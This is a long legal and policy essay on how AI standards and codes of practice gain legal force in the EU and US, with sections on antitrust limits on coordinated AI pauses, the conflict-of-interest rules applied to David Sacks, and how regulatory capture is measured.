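California can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, although the state's wording looks weakest because it only requires a developer to describe what it does. If the framework promises to follow a particular industry standard, that standard binds the developer, even if no legislator has read it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to promise less.

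A federal regulation adopts one edition of a standard, while the Texas and Colorado wording refers to the "latest version" and so keeps up with whatever the outside body publishes next. NIST is a government agency, but ISO is a private organisation. If ISO revised its AI standard, Colorado's defence as first written would change without any vote in Colorado. Volokh discusses this kind of open-ended reference. State courts have often accepted such references when the outside body writes its standards for its own purposes. A reference would be harder to justify if the body revised its standard mainly to improve its members' legal defence.

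Mueller and Yoo distinguish technical standards, which might specify a test, from management standards, which describe how an organisation should run itself. NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are management standards. Under both, a company is expected to identify, measure and manage its risks, but it mostly decides for itself how much risk is too much, so it could follow either document carefully and still release a dangerous model.

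None of the four laws in the table gives legal effect to a private verifier's certificate, but California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. Under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, by contrast, a verifier's approval does not protect the developer from claims by injured people. The California approach would give developers a strong reason to submit to verification, but an injured person could lose a lawsuit because of a judgement by a private body the developer had selected. That makes the rules on who pays the verifier and who can revoke its licence much more important.

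### Contracts and negligence cases

Government contracts can make a voluntary standard as binding as a regulation. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information does not bind private companies by itself, but the Defense Department writes it into its contracts. A contractor that accepts payment without meeting the requirements may be liable for making a false claim. In 2025, Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations of this kind. If agencies began to require ISO/IEC 42001 from AI suppliers, a developer that had treated its certificate as marketing could face similar liability.

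The leading American negligence decision on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Companies therefore cannot decide what counts as reasonable care in law just by agreeing on a low standard.

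When an agency incorporates a voluntary standard into a safety regulation, it does more to hurt companies that depart from the standard than to protect those that follow it. Courts in many states treat an unexcused violation of such a regulation as negligence in itself. Following the standard is usually good evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the company should have done more.

Organizations that write standards can occasionally be liable as well. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, a private body whose standards most blood banks followed. The plaintiff had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, after the association had advised against a screening test. The case is unusual, and other courts have been less willing to hold standards bodies liable. Still, an AI standards body that rejected a test its own engineers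 had recommended might have reason to worry about a similar claim.

### How a European AI standard gains legal force

The EU's system is more formal. The AI Act sets broad requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other aspects of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the details. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, develop them in a joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021.

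The European Commission described the procedure in its reply of February 2026 to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request. It sent the first one for AI in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025.
2. JTC 21's experts write the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Seven had registered by early 2026, and their main job is to explain the law. They do not draft.
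3. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
4. Commission staff review the finished standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A requirement should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, for instance, and its tests should be reproducible.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A member state or the European Parliament may object later, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

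A harmonised standard gains legal effect when its reference is published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), AI systems that follow the standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For example, a standard on record-keeping would give no presumption about accuracy.

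The presumption can also determine whether a company needs an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product use that option only if it has also applied standards covering all of the act's requirements for such systems. Until those standards exist, the manufacturer would normally have to hire an assessor. The committee's work therefore affects the cost of selling a product as well as its design.

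Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself as a fallback, through an implementing act that national officials vote on. It must first have asked for a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, not followed the request or dealt poorly with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

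Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they put more pressure on companies, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent (text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, 2024). The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any for the time being, although the standards were already late. It preferred to consider guidance, which would help companies but give them no presumption.

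### Late standards and a later law

The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. Two months before the deadline, the Commission had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package" of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards also allowed the committee to publish a standard after a successful vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual final vote. At a committee meeting in November, the Commission was still pressing for "long-overdue" standards (CEN-CENELEC's *The state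 of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*).

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Standards on other subjects, such as risk management, had been due to follow by the end of the year.

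EN 18286 exists partly because the Commission had rejected the easier option of using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI, after finding that it had different aims and a different idea of risk. Broadly, the ISO standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. Following ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have helped a company defend itself in Colorado, but it gives the company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act in the EU.

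The delay in the standards contributed to a change in the law. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending regulation lists late standards and slow preparations by national authorities among its reasons. The Commission's account suggests that poor drafts held the committee up, not that companies stalled on purpose. Still, a private committee that falls behind can bring about a postponement that lobbyists might have struggled to win. Such delays would matter less if the Commission had common specifications ready.

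### Standards as part of EU law

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) made it difficult for EU lawyers to treat harmonised standards as private documents, as they had long been able to do. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such rock.

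The Court of Justice agreed to interpret the standard because it "forms part of EU law". A private body had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its control, and the reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. The Court also held that the presumption in favour of goods that met the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether they were fit for sale under a contract. By the same reasoning, a company that follows an AI standard may satisfy the regulator and still lose a contract claim brought by a customer.

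In 2022 the Court considered a tobacco law that simply referred to ISO's methods for measuring tar and nicotine. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that the testing machine leaves open tiny filter holes that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so the measurements may be too low. The Court upheld the law. It held that ISO standards not published in the Official Journal could not bind the general public, but could bind manufacturers, who could get the text through their national standards bodies.

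Public.Resource.Org, the organisation from the American copyright case, also sued in Europe. It and an Irish group had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice ordered access. It held that the public has an overriding interest in reading harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Court relied on the rule of law and the public's right to see documents, whereas the American judges relied on fair use.

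The ruling covers finished standards. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, asked the Commission for the minutes of a working group in JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards, and for the affiliations of the committee's experts. The Commission replied that it held neither. The standards bodies' online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what. The Commission also said that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites the standard, and that it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

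The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before it approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

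American law would not help much here, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover a private standards body unless an agency manages or controls it. In both the United States and Europe, the public can comment on a draft but may not know whose engineers proposed each clause.

### Whether *Meroni* limits the standards bodies

The EU's doctrine on delegating power dates from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies operate a scheme that subsidised scrap iron, and the Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that it can strictly review. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy, and it may not use delegation to escape its own duties, such as giving reasons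 for decisions.

The Court applied the doctrine more flexibly in 2014. An EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. It also noted that the agency was a public EU body, whereas those in *Meroni* were private. This distinction could mean that private bodies should get less discretion.

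Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to CEN and CENELEC. Some argue it doesn't, because nobody has given the two bodies any power: they could write AI standards without a request, companies don't have to follow the standards, and the standards have no legal effect until the Commission cites them. Harm Schepel's *The Constitution of Private Governance* (2005) gives this view some support by describing standard-setting as a system with its own institutions and procedures, rather than something borrowed from the state.

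Others think this is too formal. The legal scholar Linda Senden questioned in 2017, after *James Elliott*, whether European standardisation fits the EU's constitutional rules. The concern is stronger for AI, because a standard on bias or human oversight involves value judgements that a standard on crushed rock does not. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that standardisation was arguably where "the real rule-making" under the AI Act would occur. A small company that cannot afford to prove compliance another way may also have to follow the standard in practice.

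The Court's wording in *James Elliott* supports the defenders. The Court described the standard as a measure "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission", and its Advocate General spoke of a "controlled" delegation. But the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman suggests that its control is weaker. The Commission said it was "not empowered to interfere" in a standard's technical content if the standard followed the right procedure and met the law's requirements. The Commission can refuse a standard or cite only part of it, but it cannot rewrite it.

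American judges have treated the government's power to modify private rules as important. The coal commission of 1940 could modify the producers' prices, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the first horse racing law partly because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the private authority's rules. The EU system's best defence is probably that developers may legally ignore a harmonised standard, whereas horse trainers had to obey the authority's rules. That defence weakens if standards become the only affordable way to comply, or if the European Commission approves standards it cannot properly check. A challenger would probably attack the Commission's decision to cite a standard, and would have the strongest case if the standard settled an ethical question the legislators had left open.

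### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A code of practice, rather than JTC 21's standards, covers the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, because the 2025 request is limited to high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the drafting, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led one of the groups on safety. Roughly a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The chairs published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

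Companies could comment on each draft, and model developers had separate workshops with the chairs, but the experts decided on the text. This gave companies less formal power than they have in a standards body, where their employees can draft clauses. Some of the content did change in a direction that developers might welcome. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The final version names four that signatories must always assess:

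- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies had more control over whether to be bound. They could sign one chapter and not the others, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and said the code went beyond the AI Act.

Signing the code has a modest legal effect. A provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties under the act, but one that has not signed must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Under the July 2026 amendment, codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

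| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Private standards committee | Commission | Independent experts, with companies and others taking part |
| Who gives it legal effect | Commission, by citing it | Commission, after national officials vote | Commission, by judging it adequate |
| What a company gains | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |
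| What a company must do if it departs | Show compliance another way | Justify an equivalent solution | Show another adequate way to comply |

Although the code is voluntary, it affects how the EU enforces the AI Act. The AI Office has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including duties to address the risks of the most advanced ones, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The office has said that when it supervises signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

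Lawyers have begun to read the code as if it were legislation. Measure 8.1 tells signatories to assign four responsibilities for serious risks within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets those words by their ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a court would interpret a statute, and turns them into a detailed checklist. A company that signed in 2025 could find that it had agreed to more than it thought. It could withdraw, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office that its own methods were good enough.

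## What antitrust and conflict-of-interest law forbid

Antitrust and conflict-of-interest law limit the insiders themselves, whichever group they work through. Antitrust law forbids competitors to use a shared standard to hurt a rival or to agree not to compete. Conflict-of-interest law forbids government advisers to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless an official waives the rule. Companies worry more about antitrust law because injured customers and rivals can sue for three times their losses, while only the Justice Department can prosecute a conflict of interest.

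### The boiler letter

In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. A vice president of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which 46 states had adopted.

He and his colleagues planned a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay met the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, who had helped plan it. The chairman drafted a reply that cast doubt on such devices, and the society sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

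In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. Customers believed the letter because of the society's reputation, and the Court thought the threat of damages would make the society supervise its volunteers.

An AI standards body could therefore owe damages for what one lab's employee does in its name. The abuse in the boiler case was in a reply about the code, not in the code itself. Suppose a small developer asks whether its cheaper method of testing a model meets the standard, and an engineer from a large lab writes the answer. Few people read such replies, so they may be easier to abuse than the drafting of the standard.

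### Packing a vote

In 1980 a maker of plastic electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic in its electrical code. Many states and cities routinely adopted that code as law. Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to recruit 230 people to join the association and vote no. The steel companies paid over $100,000 for the recruits' membership and attendance, and group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

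Allied had followed the association's rules. It argued that it had been petitioning government, because governments would adopt the code. This was a serious argument, since the Supreme Court had held in 1961 that railroads could campaign together for laws that hurt truckers, whatever their motive. The Court reasoned that officials need to hear from the people they govern, and that officials, not the railroads, would decide whether to pass the laws. This protection does not cover a "sham", such as a company filing baseless objections only to delay a rival.

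In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court rejected Allied's defence by seven votes to two. The voting members had a financial interest and were not accountable to the public, and builders avoided plastic conduit partly because the code left it out, regardless of what any government did. Indian Head, the plastic company, did not seek damages caused by governments adopting the code, so the Court did not have to decide whether Allied would have been liable for them.

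AI companies may therefore jointly lobby Congress for a testing law that small developers cannot afford, but they may not fill a private committee with their own staff to get the same test into a standard. The difference matters even if an agency is likely to copy the standard, because the agency has to take comments from the small developers first.

### Dentists and their rivals

A seat on a government board does not necessarily protect an insider either. Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When beauticians and shopping-centre kiosks began to whiten teeth at lower prices, the board sent them at least 47 letters telling them to stop. Most of the complaints behind the letters were about prices rather than injuries.

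State governments are generally immune from federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board did not have this immunity. A state board controlled by active members of the industry it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must have the power to veto or change a decision, must not work in the industry, and must actually review the substance of the decision rather than just have the option to.

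This antitrust test is stricter than the constitutional test for federal agencies in the telephone fund case, where approval counted "regardless of how freely given". In 1992 the Court had also refused antitrust immunity to insurance companies whose jointly set prices took effect unless a state objected. So if California let a board of AI executives license models, and officials signed whatever the board sent them, the arrangement might satisfy the state's constitution but still leave the executives open to an antitrust suit.

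### What federal approval protects

For federal schemes, judges ask whether Congress meant to displace antitrust law, rather than directly applying the Court's supervision test for state boards. If Congress did not say so, they look for a real conflict between the scheme and antitrust law. In 1963 the New York Stock Exchange lost a case after it made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without explanation, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the exchange won a case about fixed commissions because the SEC had power over them and had used it.

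Informal approval from an official does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their programme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court said the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it. So even if the Super Intelligence Force welcomed an industry self-regulator, the regulator's members could still be sued.

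The Defense Production Act offers a more secure route. It lets the President sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and a company that follows one has a defence to antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement to slow AI development could perhaps qualify, but only if the President wanted one.

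The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge their standards work under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time also faces single rather than triple damages. The Act doesn't protect the companies whose employees write the standards, or agreements to fix prices or divide a market.

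To qualify, a body must be open and balanced in the way that federal policy asks of consensus bodies, and the labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not be. A similar question arose in 2018, when the security-testing company NSS Labs sued several antivirus companies and their standards organisation, alleging that they had agreed to boycott testers who didn't follow the organisation's testing standard. The Justice Department told the court that it was too early in the case to assume that the 2004 act protected the organisation. NSS later dropped the suit.

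### Tests, certificates and delays

An agreement among AI labs on how to test for dangerous capabilities is fairly ordinary standard-setting, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The labs' legal position would be weaker if they designed the test around their own products or used the meetings to exchange launch dates and prices.

Certifying auditors is riskier, because it can shut companies out. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies would not supply gas for its heaters because the heaters lacked a trade association's seal of approval, and that its rivals had influenced the association's tests. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An AI auditor could make a similar claim if the labs refused to certify it because it was too strict. So could a developer if the large cloud providers agreed to host only certified models. A cloud provider that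 made that choice by itself would face much less legal risk.

A joint delay is the hardest to defend. Courts treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one lab's failure of a safety test would make the others pause work on similar models. A lab that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal contract to pause carries the most. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor fall somewhere between, because one lab's failure still holds back another lab's product. The labs need commitments, verification and penalties to trust one another, and a plaintiff would use each of these as evidence of an agreement.

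Safety may not excuse an agreement that limits competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous to the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI labs, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. But the people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the main difference is that an AI catastrophe could kill far more people. That might persuade a judge, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it.

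### What the labs and the agencies said

In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew guidelines that had, since 2000, described some "safety zones" for collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). Comments closed on 24 April (DLA Piper, 2026).

The director of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, has testified that its members are cautious even about discussing how to identify "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites this testimony in support of a bipartisan bill of 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The article was written by people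 who had developed an earlier version of the proposal, and it acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also keep the labs apart.

The bill would protect AI companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address six kinds of security risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A company would have to prove it acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before joining a delay. The department could still ask a court to stop the conduct. Congress passed a similar law for cybersecurity in 2015, a year after the agencies said that antitrust should not block legitimate information sharing. Just Security argues that agency statements are not enough because they don't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

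On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Three days later FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was speaking personally, but he now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the administration described the labs' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

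On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They say that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to the labs asking for an exemption.

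The plaintiffs will probably struggle to show that public praise for an essay was an agreement and not just a shared hope that someone would arrange one. Their case would be much stronger if emails showed the labs agreeing on dates or limits. Defending such a case is expensive even for a company that wins.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many still wanted guidance, and several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a plan. A letter would take months and wouldn't stop a private suit, but it seems a sensible first step for the Standards Authority, which has a specific plan to describe. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,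 by Miller, a practising lawyer, also argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

### The criminal conflict-of-interest law

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know will affect their financial interests. The ban covers advice as well as decisions. It also applies when the matter would affect the financial interests of an employee's spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if it was wilful.

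How much AI policy the law covers depends on the meaning of "particular matter". An adviser who owns shares in a chip maker may not work on that company's export licence. He also may not help write a rule about AI chips in general, because it concerns an identifiable industry. He may work on a broad plan for economic growth, even though chip makers would benefit along with everyone else.

Section 208 also applies to special government employees, the temporary staff whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. But they can keep their private jobs and salaries, which regular employees usually can't. Section 208 doesn't apply to an executive who only telephones officials or an engineer on a private standards committee, because neither is a government employee.

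The official who appointed the employee may waive the ban after finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the employee's work. For a member of an advisory committee, the official only has to certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. A regulation also lets committee members who are special government employees advise on rules for their employer's whole industry without a waiver, as long as the rules don't affect the employer differently from its competitors. That exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer, so a founder whose fortune is in company stock would still need a waiver.

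Agencies can avoid these rules by appointing a committee member as a "representative" of an industry. Representatives speak for a group's interests, so the government doesn't treat them as its employees and section 208 doesn't apply. This is reasonable when everyone knows that a member speaks for the chip makers. It becomes a loophole when an agency wants a member's independent expertise but appoints him as a representative anyway. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found several departments doing this. On an AI committee, the representative label would let a lab's chief scientist vote on a recommendation about the lab's own models without disclosing any shares.

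### The case of David Sacks

David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025).

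On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, waived "any conflict of interest" for David Sacks in matters that affect the digital asset industry generally, in a memo quoted by The Lever. Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but reasoned that his remaining crypto interests were a small share of his wealth. They came to less than 3.8 percent of his investment assets, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

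Under the statute, officials must ask whether an interest would sway the person's judgement. A percentage is a doubtful measure of that for a very rich man, since 3.8 percent of a billion dollars is $38 million, though the same sum would matter more to someone with less money. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch, what it had advised. The White House was legally required to consult the office but not to follow its advice. President Trump had dismissed the office's director a month before the waiver.

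The White House also waived the rules for AI. Sacks sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI, according to The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, NPR (2025) reported.

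In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached his 130th day on 25 July. The White House said it counted only days on which he did government work. That is close to the official rule, which counts any day on which the employee is paid or does more than trivial tasks, but outsiders could not check the count. Sacks had planned to spend half his time in Washington. Half of a five-day week is exactly 130 days a year, so government work on any other day, even from California, would have put him over the limit.

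Exceeding the 130-day limit might not have mattered much. Under the ethics office's guidance, people whose agency honestly expected them to stay under it keep their special status for the rest of the year even if they go over. The agency is supposed to reassess before the next year starts.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of PCAST. Committee work takes far fewer than 130 days a year, so he is unlikely to reach the limit there. Section 208 still applies to him if the White House made him a special government employee again, but not if he sits as a representative. In June he praised a change in Trump's executive order on AI that cut the government's voluntary review of new models from 90 days to 30, calling it a "game changer" that let the labs comply without delaying their models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). It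 isn't clear whether he had argued for the change. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top adviser to Trump on AI.

### Who enforces these rules

| Rule | Who can enforce it | How often they do |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general, and injured customers or rivals | Private plaintiffs file several hundred federal suits a year, but few concern technical standards |
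| Section 208 | The Justice Department; agencies can also discipline their staff | Usually a handful of prosecutions and settlements a year |
| The 130-day limit | The agency that employs the adviser | Rarely, and going over the limit carries no penalty of its own |

The Office of Government Ethics writes rules and gives advice, but it cannot prosecute anyone. Competitors cannot sue under section 208, even if a conflicted adviser's rule ruins their business. For a White House adviser, the President's lawyers grant the waiver and the President's Attorney General decides whether to prosecute. A later administration could bring charges, usually within five years, but a jury would be unlikely to convict someone who had followed a written waiver. When Warren wrote in May 2025, Sacks had not answered her letter from two months earlier. She was the senior member of her committee's minority, which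 cannot issue a subpoena by itself.

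## Whether industry influence changes the rules

The laws on committees, delegation and conflicts of interest all assume that insiders may shape rules in their own favour. It is hard to establish whether they have done so in AI, because a company can want a rule that is also good for everyone else.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a good rule that companies persuaded officials to adopt is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence.

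To show regulatory capture, a researcher needs to know who took part, what they asked for, what changed as a result and whether the public lost by it. Most studies of AI policy establish one or two of these facts. The last is the hardest to establish because people disagree about what AI rules are for. Wei and colleagues recorded 14 different goals across 17 interviews with experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about safety could disagree about whether a weak rule had hurt the public.

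### Interviews, news reports and head counts

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people in government, universities and civil society. They invited nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about at all. They named advocacy in 13 interviews and the funding and shaping of academic research in 10.

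Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about the classic danger of large companies lobbying for heavy rules to keep out small ones. The study is a fair guide to what informed people suspected in early 2024. But the United States had few AI rules to capture then, and the counts reflect what experts found plausible, which may differ from how often it happened.

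*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. One of the two most common categories covers how companies frame the debate, but arguing publicly against a rule is lawful, and companies that do so are sometimes right. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their counts depend on what journalists chose to cover.

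In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the 143 people it could identify on JTC 21, the committee that writes the EU's AI standards. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The European Ombudsman's inquiry did not settle whether that balance was acceptable. The membership figures don't show whose proposals ended up in the standards.

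Spending figures do not show whether industry influence changes the rules. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). In the United States, the campaign group Public Citizen estimates that the technology industry has spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and the Republicans (Claypool, 2026, *Big Tech Embraces Trump*). Companies presumably expect something in return, but donors do not all want the same thing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a group that backs Trump, and OpenAI then supported an executive order that Trump postponed after other technology figures objected.

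### Comparing requests with final texts

A better method is to compare what companies asked for with what officials wrote. This works well for American regulations because agencies publish both the public comments and the final rule.

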